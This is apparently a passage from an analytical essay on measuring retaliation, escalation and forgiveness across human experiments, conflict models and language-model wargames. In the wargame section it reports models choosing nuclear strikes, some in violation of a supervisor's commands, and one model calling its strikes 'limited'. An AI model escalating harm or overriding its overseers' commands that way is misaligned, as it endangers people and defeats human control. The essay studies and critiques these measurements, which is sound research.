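The follow-up *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* (McCurry, Donaldson and May, 2025) reanalysed most of the couples' data together with games between 29 pairs of friends. It predicted each blast from both players' recent levels, the latest change in those levels (called velocity) and the change in that change (acceleration). The model allowed for stable differences between individuals and pairs. This matters because some couples were louder than others, which could produce part of the earlier correlation of 0.44 without any retaliation. The opponent's last level still had a clear effect, of 0.44 levels for each level received.

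The researchers found cycles of rising and falling aggression. In their description, one player turns up the volume, the opponent at first tries to de-escalate and then retaliates, and the first player backs down. The evidence for the opponent's restraint is that the opponent's latest increase had a negative coefficient, −0.35. But that coefficient holds the last level fixed. If $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the opponent's last three blasts, starting with the most recent, the opponent's part of the model is

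$$0.44L_1 - 0.35(L_1-L_2) + 0.11(L_1-2L_2+L_3) = 0.20L_1+0.13L_2+0.11L_3$$

All three weights are positive, so a louder blast from the opponent leads to a louder reply straight away, and the replies get louder still if the opponent stays loud. This looks more like delayed matching than de-escalation.

The evidence for cycles is better in the players' own histories, where the same rearrangement gives the second- and third-last blasts negative weights. A player who has been loud for a while tends to turn the volume down. But the average cycle is small. A wave fitted to the average blast in each round rises and falls by 0.16 levels around 3.42, about once every seven rounds, which is less than the typical scatter of 0.29 around the curve. The fitting procedure also adjusted the length of the cycle, which makes it easier to find some wave in 30 averages.

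The follow-up also found that men and women in mixed-gender pairs chose similar volumes overall, but the man was about 11 times as likely as the woman to be the first to choose a blast at or above the pair's average.

### Equal replies that come out larger

Someone can aim for a ratio of exactly 1 and still exceed it. Shergill and colleagues showed this with a force-matching task, which *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) describes and analyses. A motor presses a lever against a participant's left index finger. The participant then tries to reproduce the sensation, either by pressing the lever with the right index finger or by moving a slider or joystick that controls the motor. People consistently press too hard with the finger but come much closer with the slider or joystick. The usual explanation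 is that the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause and weakens the sensation, so a push of equal force feels too light.

Shergill and colleagues also studied pairs of people who took turns trying to return the force they had just felt, but each returned a larger one. Neither person has to be angry or want to escalate for this to happen, but an observer who calculated retaliation ratios would see every reply exceed the provocation.

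How fast such an exchange grows depends on whether the error is a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. Valè and colleagues tested both possibilities on data from several experiments, one of them with 121 participants, and found decisive evidence for a proportion. They compared each person's direct push with the force the same person produced through the slider or joystick, rather than with the original force. Any error in remembering the original force affects both, so the comparison isolates the effect of pressing directly.

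As an illustration, suppose that two people each return 30% too much. A first push of 1 newton becomes 1.3⁶, or 4.8 newtons, by the sixth reply. If each instead added a fixed 0.3 newtons, the sixth reply would be 2.8. (The evidence for a proportional error comes from people pressing on their own fingers, so its extension to two people is an inference.)

Researchers disagree about why the sensation weakens. In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) point out that people also feel an outside touch less if it arrives during a movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before one, although no prediction based on the movement could include it. They propose that the brain has to give less weight to sensory evidence to move at all. They also note that people with schizophrenia, whose sensations weaken less, match forces more accurately than others. This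 makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the overshoot.

It's not obvious what could play this role in an artificial agent, because a language model that reads both sides' points in its prompt receives the same kind of number for the harm it does and the harm it suffers. One possibility is that the accounting, rather than anything like perception, causes the escalation. Suppose a program shows a model what it lost and what it spent, but not what its opponent lost. At a fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 3, a model trying to spend as much as it lost would take 3 points from its opponent for every point it lost. Two such models would go from 1 point to 3 to 9 and then reach the maximum.

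A model may also describe its own acts more mildly than its opponent's. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described its choice of multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". That may be only rhetoric. A proper test would have a model rate the severity of the same strike once as the sender and once as the target. Payne didn't run such a test, and without one there is no good evidence that language models underrate the harm they do.

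### When replies grow without limit

Whether harm keeps growing depends on both agents' rules. Suppose A and B each follow a straight line, with intercepts $a_A$ and $a_B$ and slopes $b_A$ and $b_B$, both positive. If A gives $x$ points, B replies with $a_B + b_B x$, and A's next move is

$$x' = a_A + b_A(a_B + b_B x) = (a_A + b_A a_B) + b_A b_B\,x$$

If the product $b_A b_B$ is not 1, there is one level at which A's next move would be the same as its last:

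$$x^* = \frac{a_A + b_A a_B}{1 - b_A b_B}$$

Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives $x' - x^* = b_A b_B\,(x - x^*)$, so each exchange multiplies the distance from $x^*$ by the product of the slopes. If the product is below 1, harm settles at $x^*$. If the product is above 1, the distance grows, and with positive intercepts harm increases from any starting point. If the product is 1, harm rises by the same amount in every exchange, or stays level if both intercepts are zero.

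Whether a conflict escalates depends on whether the product of both agents' slopes is above 1. If the slopes are 1.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.9, so the conflict calms down even though one agent overreacts. Harm keeps growing with slopes of 1.3 and 0.8, whose product is 1.04, even though one agent underreacts.

Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races have a similar structure. Each country arms in response to its rival's weapons and holds back because of the burden of its own. The race escalates without limit if the product of the two reactions exceeds the product of the two restraints. Dividing each country's reaction by its restraint gives a slope like those above, and the product of the two slopes has the same threshold of 1.

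For the twelve-turn record, the product is 0.672 × 0.833 = 0.56, so

$$x^* = \frac{0.096 + 0.672 \times 1.00}{1 - 0.56} \approx 1.7$$

for A, and 1.00 + 0.833 × 1.745, or about 2.5, for B. Harm neither explodes nor vanishes. B's intercept is mainly responsible for keeping it going, because with both intercepts at zero the same slopes would bring harm down to nothing.

The actual record ends with three zeros. The forecast misses them because it uses a single line for each agent, which can't represent a change of policy partway through. Every reply up to turn 5 was at least as large as the provocation, while A's replies from turn 6 onward were half as large or nothing. The scale also caps harm at 10 points, so with a product above 1, harm would climb to 10 and stay there, producing a long series of ratios equal to 1.

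The condition helps explain why the couples retaliated without escalating. If both partners raise their blasts by 0.44 levels for each level received, the product of their slopes is only 0.19. If we ignore any direct effect of a player's own last level, the predicted steady volume is 2.00/(1 − 0.44), or 3.6, close to the observed 3.42. Two men from the testosterone group in the experiment by Wagels and colleagues, each with a slope of 0.18, would have a product of 0.03, while two people who each return 30% too much force have a product of 1.69.

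### Actions with no common unit

Ratios and slopes require the provocation and the reply to be measured in the same unit, and many conflicts have no such unit. For example, a government can answer a hostile message with sanctions, or sanctions with an attack. Designers of crisis simulations usually deal with this by giving each action a severity score.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example with language models. In its wargame, the same model ran eight fictional nations, which chose from 27 actions on each of 14 turns. The researchers sorted the actions into six categories and gave them these weights.

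| Category | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | Waiting, sending a message | 0 |
| Posturing | Forming an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Public criticism, trade restrictions | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 |

A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum of the weights of its actions. With these weights, five public criticisms count as much as one full nuclear attack, and a full attack counts no more than a tactical strike. The score measures how severe a nation's actions are, not who provoked whom, so escalation in the sense used here would appear as a rise over time. In the scenario without an initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 on the first turn to 26.02 on the last. GPT-4's rose from 4.85 to 10.80 midway, then fell to 5.75.

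The choice of weights changes how the models rank. The table below gives the average scores for the same scenario, then two recalculations based on the number of actions in each category. The first recalculation drops posturing and de-escalation but keeps the weights of 12, 28 and 60. The second counts only violent and nuclear actions. All figures are per nation per turn.

| Model | Published score | Escalation only | Violent and nuclear only |
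|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 10.36 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 3.91 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.46 | 1.71 |

GPT-4 goes from second place to last, and Llama from last to second. GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions in this scenario, but it took about three times as many actions as Llama, and much of its score came from posturing. Rivera and colleagues call Llama one of the most escalation-prone models and GPT-4 one of the most escalation-averse, though their average scores suggest the reverse.

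Some comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. GPT-3.5 took the most actions in each of the three escalation categories. Llama took more escalatory actions per simulation than Claude (13.4 against 10.2), more violent or nuclear actions (6.4 against 0.2), and more nuclear actions (0.4 against 0). Any positive weights that increase with severity will therefore rank Llama above Claude on these categories. The order of GPT-4 and Llama does depend on the weights, because GPT-4 escalated more often but Llama's escalation was more violent.

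Those models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. Payne's 2026 simulation used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, with a ladder of 30 options from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1000). The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, so they could not have chosen options by their scores. Payne reports how often each model reached each of four thresholds.

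| Threshold | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude ranks highest at 450 and 850 and lowest at 1000. Each model played 14 games, so the last row represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. In both of those GPT-5.2 games, the model chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to 1000. Only Gemini deliberately started a strategic nuclear war.

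The ladder also ranks a threat against cities, at 850, above an actual tactical strike, at 450. A model that made the threat without using any weapon would therefore count as having passed the threshold for tactical use. Payne's rules for calculating territory, however, place the threat below the strike until one side has used a nuclear weapon, by counting it as 350 instead of 850.

Retaliation ratios mean little on such a scale. Answering a tactical strike with a threat against cities has a ratio of 1.9, slightly lower than the ratio of 2 for answering a recalled ambassador (10) with limited sanctions (20). Recording only whether a reply was higher, lower or on the same rung is safer. Payne does something close to this, finding that opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions and after 18% of those at 450 or above. These figures depend on the order of the rungs but not on their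 spacing. The remaining 75% and 82% combine cases where the opponent escalated with any where it stayed at the same level.

Newer games have a simpler form of the same problem. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies the language of the prompt across nine models, in a game where two nations each choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10 every round. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, 9 arms nuclear weapons and 10 launches them. Averaging these levels treats the step from 9 to 10 as no bigger than the step from 0 to 1. Only one nation has nuclear weapons, and the other can't go above 8, so even its most hostile reply to a 9 has a ratio below 1. It can't reply to a 10 at all, because a launch destroys it and ends the game.

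## When a feud ends

Two agents who return exactly one point for every point they receive never escalate, but they also never stop. Their retaliation ratio stays at 1 however long the feud lasts, so it doesn't measure duration. To measure duration, an analyst first has to define what counts as a feud and when it has ended.

The three-act minimum keeps an attack and a single reply from counting as a feud, and Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, used it too. The definition also needs a gap, meaning the number of quiet turns that must pass before the feud is over. In the twelve-turn record, B's forced 2 points open a run that lasts until turn 7. If one quiet turn ends a feud, this one has seven acts. But A gives nothing on turn 8, and B attacks again on turn 9. If it takes two quiet turns in a row to end a feud, this one lasts until turn 9 and has eight acts.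 (The longer version is a little less mutual, because B made the last two attacks without any attack by A in between.)

The stopping hazard depends on the same choices. There are eight attacks in the record, and each gave the other agent an opportunity to reply. Six drew an immediate reply and two did not, so the hazard is 2/8, or 0.25. That figure covers every exchange, including B's isolated attack on turn 9. Counting only the opportunities after a third act leaves turns 4 to 8, with one stop in five, or 0.20. If one quiet turn does not end a feud, only one of the eight attacks has no successor, and the hazard falls to 0.125. A published hazard means little without the gap and the minimum length behind it. (Both of the stops were A's, so the pooled figure also hides a difference between the partners.)

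Suppose the hazard $h$ is the same at every opportunity. The chance of at least one more retaliation is then $1-h$, the chance of at least two more is $(1-h)^2$, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further retaliations:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-h)^k = \frac{1-h}{h}$$

A feud with a hazard of 0.5 has on average one more act to come, one with the hazard of 0.25 from the record has three, and one with a hazard of 0.1 has nine. Small hazards need precise estimates, because a drop from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the expected number from 9 to 19. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report a closely related measure for language models in the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of a return to cooperation after mutual defection.

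The formula can be badly wrong when different pairs have different hazards. If half of all feuding pairs stop with probability 0.5 at each opportunity and the other half with probability 0.1, then 30% of feuds end at the first opportunity, 24% of those remaining end at the second, and 19% of those still remaining end at the third. The rate falls only because the pairs that stop quickly drop out, but this can look as if feuds harden with time. The true average is five further retaliations, whereas putting the initial 30% into the formula gives 2.3.

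### Feuds in groups and in pairs

Fehl and colleagues gave first-year biology students at four German and Austrian universities repeated chances to feud. Ninety-six of them played in groups of four. Each began with €20 and played a public goods game with the same multiplier of 1.6 as before, but could only choose whether to contribute €1. Five punishment rounds followed. In each round, a player could spend up to €1 on punishing each of the others, and every 10 cents spent took 30 cents from the target. Everyone saw who had punished whom.

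Another 42 students played in pairs. The decision about the €1 was now a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned €0.60 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained €0.80 and the cooperator lost €0.20. Five punishment rounds also followed, but players could choose only whether to punish, not how much. Punishing cost the punisher €0.50 and the target €1.50. Groups went through the sequence three times and pairs five times, always with new partners. Nobody knew in advance how many rounds there would be.

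| | Groups of four | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of feuds | 71 | 12 |
| Feuds per group or pair in each period | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Average length in rounds | 3.89 | 3.20 |
| Ended because the rounds ran out | 46% | 58% |
| Ended by a player who had cooperated | 24% | 33% |
| Ended by a player who had defected | 30% | 8% |

A group of four contains six pairs of players, so 0.99 feuds per group is about 0.16 per pair, not far above the 0.11 in two-player games. This weakens Fehl and colleagues' conclusion that groups provide the setting for feuds and pairs do not. Other differences between the games could account for the remaining gap. The cheapest punishment cost five times as much in pairs as in groups, and players cooperated about 80% of the time in pairs against 62% in groups, so there was less to punish in pairs.

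In the groups, players punished those who had just punished them. The researchers estimated this effect separately for each round and found coefficients of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.43 in rounds 2 to 4 and 0.20 in round 5, the last. These coefficients are not directly comparable to the slopes for A and B, because the model predicts the logarithm of punishment. Each extra unit of punishment a player received multiplied the punishment they were expected to give by about 1.5 or 1.6 in rounds 2 to 4 and by 1.2 in round 5.

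After the first period, players could guess which round would be the last, and in each later period about ten of the 96 spent large sums in that round, about 85 to 90 cents each. The lower figure for the last round therefore doesn't mean that players had calmed down. Roughly 30% of these ten or so players were answering a punishment from round 4, and 40% or more were answering one from rounds 1 to 3. The model includes only the previous round's punishment, so it misses delayed revenge. The definition of a feud misses it too, because a player who waits from round 2 until round 5 to retaliate breaks the run.

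The first punishment was less likely to lead to a feud when it was deserved. When a contributor punished a non-contributor in round 1, which happened 106 times, a feud followed in 23% of cases. The other 68 first-round punishments were by non-contributors against contributors or between players who had made the same choice, and about half led to feuds. Because deserved punishment was more common, it still started roughly 24 feuds, compared with roughly 34 for the rest. The students also chose whom to punish, and someone who fines a contributor may be more willing than most to carry on a feud. The difference may therefore partly reflect the punishers' characters rather than the injustice of the fine. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to impose the first punishment.

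Players who feuded finished with an average of €10.44, and those who never did finished with €17.05. Feuding may not account for the whole gap, since the same players may also have exchanged fines with others outside the feud. Cooperation still rose, from 48% of players in the first period to 66% and then 72%. Fehl and colleagues attribute this to the heavy first-round fines on non-contributors. The experiment had no groups without punishment or without the chance to retaliate, so it can't show whether the feuds helped, hindered or made no difference.

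### Feuds that outlast the game

Of the 71 group feuds, 33 were still going when the rounds ran out. Their recorded lengths are only lower limits (this is called censoring), so the average length of 3.89 is too low.

A rough correction is possible from the published figures. If 33 feuds ran into the last round, players ended the other 38. Every feud had at least three acts, and the average of 3.89 implies about 0.89 × 71, or 63, further acts. After the third act there were therefore about 38 stops and 63 continuations:

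$$h \approx \frac{38}{38+63} \approx 0.38, \qquad \text{average length} \approx 3 + \frac{63}{38} \approx 4.7 \text{ acts}$$

The uncorrected average is wrong because it counts the 33 interrupted feuds as if players had ended them. Counting them the same way in the hazard would give 71/(71 + 63), or 0.53, and an average of 3.89 again.

The correction relies on averaged figures. Fehl and colleagues did most of their analyses by session, so 3.89 may be an average of session averages. If so, a session with three feuds counts as much as one with twenty. The calculation also assumes a constant hazard and extends it to sixth and seventh acts, which the game did not allow. A survival curve based on the length of each feud would avoid the averaging problem. For the pairs, the same calculation gives a hazard of 0.68 and an average of 3.5 acts, but it is based on only five stops.

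### Stopping by choice and stopping for lack of money

Engelmann and Nikiforakis had already used their open-ended punishment stages in a ten-period experiment in 2011, and feuds were rare. Only about 7% of the groups reached enough punishment stages for a three-act feud to be possible. Fehl and colleagues report 0.03 feuds per group in each period of that experiment, compared with 0.99 in their own.

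The budget is one likely reason. Players paid for punishment out of what they had earned in the current period, and they could spend all of it at once. Suppose two players have 24 units each and each punishment point fines its target 3 units, as in the later version (in 2011 the fine was 2). A gives B 6 points, which leaves A with 18 units and B with 6. B spends all 6 on a reply, which costs A 18 and leaves both with nothing. The exchange ends after two acts, one fewer than a feud requires, even if both players are still angry. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, a player could spend no more than €1 a round on any one opponent. Two players who punished each other by the maximum in all five rounds would lose €20 each, their full starting balance, and the rules allowed accounts to go below zero.

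The rule for further rounds worked in the same direction. In the open-ended design, a single stage without punishment ended the period. Fehl and colleagues ran all five rounds whatever the players did, so either side could still attack after a quiet round. Players could also delay revenge until a later round that was sure to come, whereas in the open-ended design the period might end while they waited.

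These rules affect how often feuds start as well as how soon they stop. A player who could lose everything to one reply has good reason not to punish at all, and according to Fehl and colleagues, most participants avoided feuds by not punishing. The figure of 0.03 therefore doesn't imply a high stopping hazard. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the size of the fine and whether players could choose how much to contribute, and nobody has tested how much each difference matters.

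When Engelmann and Nikiforakis extended the open-ended design to 30 periods, long feuds did appear in two of the ten groups. Because identities were fixed, someone who had run out of money could resume the feud in the next period with new earnings, so treating the end of a period as the end of a feud would split one long conflict into several short ones. Punishment fell by only about 25% from the first half of the experiment to the second, compared with about 70% in a version with a single anonymous punishment stage. The two feuding groups account for most of the punishment that persisted. Since the other eight mostly didn't feud, an average hazard over all ten groups would not describe either kind of group.

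An agent that cannot afford to reply has not chosen peace. To measure the choice, an experimenter can count only the opportunities at which the agent was able to reply:

$$h_{\text{choice}} = \frac{\text{stops by agents able to reply}}{\text{all opportunities of agents able to reply}}$$

Suppose agents stop retaliating at 20 of 100 opportunities, 12 times because they have no money left. The overall hazard of stopping is 0.20, which predicts four further retaliations. At the 88 opportunities when they could afford to retaliate, they stopped 8 times, a hazard of 0.09, which predicts ten. The lower hazard better forecasts what the same agents would do with more money, but it may still be too high, because it assumes that agents who ran out would otherwise have behaved like the rest, and the most aggressive agents probably spend their money fastest.

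### The vendetta game

In the vendetta game, which Bolle, Tan and Zizzo introduced in 2014, two players compete for one money prize. Each starts with some probability of winning it, and they take turns deciding whether to take a block of probability from the other. Part of each block goes to the taker and the rest disappears. The game ends when both players decline to take more or when nothing is left to take.

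Sugden and Wang (2020) report in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality* that players often kept taking until no further move was possible. Feuds were common even when both players had started with equal chances, and more common when they had not. Experience with the game did little to reduce them. Players who took more also reported more anger, but gain is another possible motive, since each act of taking earns the taker something.

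Sugden and Wang made the game more concrete for their experiment with 163 pairs. A competition decided which player began with nine of the twelve lottery tickets and which with three. The loser moved first. For every three tickets a player took, the player kept one and the other two went into a bin.

| | Start | Loser takes 3 | Winner takes 3 | Loser takes 3 | Loser takes 3 | Winner takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
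| Loser's tickets | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Winner's tickets | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

After the third act the winner cannot retaliate, because the loser has only two tickets and the rules require taking them in blocks of three. If the loser then leaves the winner alone, the game ends with four tickets to two, and a careless reader of the record would credit the winner with restraint. After the fifth act neither player can take anything. The feud ends here because the targets have too few tickets left to take, whereas in the open-ended punishment game it could also end because the attackers run out of money.

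In 32.5% of the games, nobody took any tickets. In 47.9%, both players ended up worse off than they started, and worse off than if the loser had taken three tickets once and both had then stopped.

The game also shows that a feud can continue after a quiet turn. Forty-nine winners had six tickets after the loser had taken three. Fourteen immediately took tickets in return, and 35 did not. Only 22 of those 35 got a second opportunity at the same point, so the loser must have taken more tickets in the other 13 games. Five of the 22 then retaliated. At least 18 of the 35 quiet moves were therefore only pauses. Sugden and Wang acknowledge that the rules may have encouraged this, because a player had to pass twice before a decision to stop became final, while a decision to take was final immediately.

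Sugden and Wang tested whether unfairness provokes feuds. In the fair version of the competition, a card game, both players could replace their cards up to three times. In the unfair version, one player could do so three times and the other only once. Pairs left the tickets untouched in 44.2% of games after the fair competition, but in only 22.4% after an unfair one that the favoured player had won.

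Chlaß (2026) objects in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions* that the vendetta game is itself unfair. The loser of the competition, who moves first, has more options than the winner on nearly every path through the game. For example, the loser can take zero, three, six or nine tickets at the start, but a winner who has just lost three can take only zero or three. She also argues that the extra cards raised a player's chance of winning, so people may have reacted to unequal chances rather than unequal rules.

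The argument about prospects weakens Sugden and Wang's comparison more than the argument about options does. The imbalance in options was the same after fair and unfair competitions, so it can't easily explain why more taking followed the unfair one. The imbalance does matter when the game is used to compare stopping hazards, because the two seats offer different choices and an agent could seem more forgiving merely because it played the winner. Chlaß's critique concerns Sugden and Wang's version and doesn't directly apply to the original game, in which some pairs began with equal chances.

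*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), a meta-analysis of 95 studies in which people could reduce each other's earnings, also found the vendetta game to be highly destructive. (Zizzo is one of the game's inventors.) Players of vendetta games chose destruction in 60% of their decisions and destroyed 51% of the maximum possible. The figures were 14% and 6% in social dilemmas with counter-punishment, such as the public goods games above, and 30% and 20% across all types of game.

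The vendetta figures come from only three articles, and these averages are unweighted, so a small experimental condition counts as much as a large one. A destruction rate divides destructive decisions by all opportunities to destroy, so it mixes starting a feud with continuing one and is not a stopping hazard. It also depends on the rules for ending a game. A peaceful pair leaves the vendetta game after a few moves, while peaceful players in the five-round design of Fehl and colleagues keep adding zeros to the average until the last round. The gap between 60% and 14% shows that the choice of game matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how readily people stop once a feud is under way.

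### Attacks that trigger more attacks

Outside the laboratory, opponents don't take turns, and there may be no obvious opportunity to reply at which to count a stop. Researchers who study real attacks often work with their timing instead. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review a family of models in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Gang violence and the reprisals it provokes are among their examples, along with earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the basic model, the rate of attacks at time $t$ is

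$$\lambda^*(t) = \lambda + \sum_{T_i < t}\mu(t-T_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant background rate, the $T_i$ are the times of earlier attacks, and $\mu$ is the extra rate that each of them adds, which usually fades with time.

The total area under $\mu$ is the branching ratio $\eta$, the average number of attacks that one attack triggers directly. Those attacks trigger $\eta^2$ more on average, then $\eta^3$, and so on. If $\eta$ is below 1, the expected total is

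$$\eta + \eta^2 + \eta^3 + \cdots = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A branching ratio of 0.5 means one further attack on average, and 0.9 means nine. At 1 or above the expected total is infinite, although a particular feud may still die out by chance. The stopping hazard is the special case in which each act draws at most one reply, with probability $1-h$, so $\eta = 1-h$ and the expected total is $(1-h)/h$, as before. The Hawkes model is more general because one attack can trigger several others after any delay, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a gap.

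The basic model does not distinguish who attacked whom, so one side that strikes five times in a week can produce a high branching ratio without any retaliation. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) describes an extension that adds a separate term for the opponent's actions. If each side responds only to the other, a feud dies out when the product of their average responses is below 1, which resembles the condition for slopes. Suppose each attack by A triggers an average of 1.5 by B, and each attack by B triggers an average of 0.5 by A. The product is 0.75, so the feud fades, but a single attack by A still leads on average to six by B and three more by A.

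Researchers applied the extended model to bomb attacks by the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland. Chuang and D'Orsogna report that attacks increased much more after British security forces killed Catholic civilians than after they killed IRA members. Counting only the blows exchanged between the two armed sides would therefore leave out the stronger provocation. The model's parameters also changed during the conflict. When the IRA split into smaller cells, the background rate of attacks rose, but each attack triggered fewer further attacks.

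Even a well-fitting model doesn't prove that attacks provoke attacks. Chuang and D'Orsogna note that clusters may also form because groups imitate one another or strike as often as they can before an opportunity closes. A change in the background rate can produce clusters too, just as bad spells made two indifferent agents look retaliatory. The daily death toll in Fallujah, Iraq, had three peaks between 2003 and 2007. In a model with a variable background rate, self-excitation accounts for most of the first peak, but increases in the background rate account for most of the other two. An analyst who assumed a constant background rate would have had little choice but to attribute all three to self-excitation.

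## Leniency and forgiveness

An agent is lenient if it lets the first harmful act pass, which can prevent a feud, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after retaliating, which can help end one. Many researchers use "forgiveness" for both or for something else, and the definition they choose can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### What researchers have counted as forgiveness

In their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah gave a name to an agent's chance of cooperating after each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round, listing the agent's own move first. Santa Barbara (1972) used the same names in a doctoral thesis that compared cooperators with non-cooperators.

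| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Name |
|---|---|---|
| CC | $p_{CC}$ | Trustworthiness |
| CD | $p_{CD}$ | Forgiveness |
| DC | $p_{DC}$ | Repentance |
| DD | $p_{DD}$ | Trust |

Studies of language models often ignore the agent's own move and count any cooperation after a defection by the other player. That rate is a weighted average,

$$\Pr(C \mid \text{other defected}) = \frac{n_{CD}\,p_{CD} + n_{DD}\,p_{DD}}{n_{CD}+n_{DD}}$$

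where $n_{CD}$ and $n_{DD}$ are the number of times each history came up. Two agents with the same $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DD}$ can have different rates if one of them spent more of the game in mutual defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues use the return from mutual defection as evidence of forgiveness, although Rapoport and Chammah would call it trust.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber measure leniency and forgiveness separately in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. For leniency, they take cases where both players had always cooperated until one defected in the previous round, and count how often the other player still cooperates. For forgiveness, they take players who cooperated in the first round, later cooperated while their partner defected, and then defected themselves in the previous round. They count how often these players cooperate again in the current round.

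In a hypothetical game, the opponent defects in rounds 3, 6 and 7 and cooperates in the others. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it defects in round 8 and cooperates again in round 9. Lenient grim trigger waits for two successive rounds with a defection in them and then never cooperates again, so it defects from round 8 onward.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
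|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Lenient grim trigger | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

| How often the agent cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Tit-for-two-tats | Lenient grim trigger |
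|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any defection by the opponent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| After CD ("forgiveness" in 1965) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| After the first defection (leniency) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| After its own retaliation (forgiveness) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| After DC ("repentance") | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| After DD ("trust") | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | none | none |

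Lenient grim trigger beats tit-for-tat in the top three rows and loses to it in the fourth. In the top row, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score zero, though tit-for-tat returns to cooperation twice and grim trigger never does.

Both of tit-for-tat's returns to cooperation count as "repentance". An agent that cooperates after defecting on a cooperator may be making up for an unprovoked attack, or it may have punished the other player and now be accepting that player's return to cooperation. The four probabilities do not distinguish these cases, because the cases differ at least one round earlier. Tit-for-tat's score in the fourth row also depends on the opponent. It missed one chance to return to cooperation, in round 8, because the opponent had just defected again.

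In the twelve-turn record, neither A nor B was lenient, since each retaliated against the first harm it received. A did not retaliate after two of B's five harmful moves, while B retaliated after all three of A's. After its own freely chosen attacks, A returned to peace in one of three chances and B in one of four. On turn 10, A did not retaliate for B's 2 points of harm, having already stopped attacking on turn 8. Only the broadest measure includes this move, because it neither followed B's first harmful act nor came directly after a retaliation by A.

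### People in a noisy game

Fudenberg and colleagues studied 384 people at Harvard. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, except in some sessions at the ratio of 4, where the probability was 1/16 or zero. Players learned of their own reversals but not of their partner's. Each person played about ten partners and never met the same one twice.

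With a ratio of 1.5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At the higher ratios, cooperative equilibria also exist.

Besides counting moves, the researchers estimated how many people used each of 20 strategies. They assumed that a player keeps to one strategy but sometimes chooses the wrong move by mistake, with the same probability $e$ in every decision. If strategy $s$ correctly predicts $m$ of a player's $n$ choices, the probability of those choices under that strategy is

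$$L(s) = (1-e)^{m}\,e^{\,n-m}$$

The method finds the mistake rate and strategy shares that make everyone's choices most probable. At the ratio of 4, the estimated mistake rate was about 9%. At that rate, if tit-for-two-tats predicts 30 of a player's 32 choices and lenient grim trigger predicts 26, the choices are about 10,000 times as probable under tit-for-two-tats. The errors that the computer introduced help distinguish the strategies, because two cooperators who never see a defection make the same moves under many of them.

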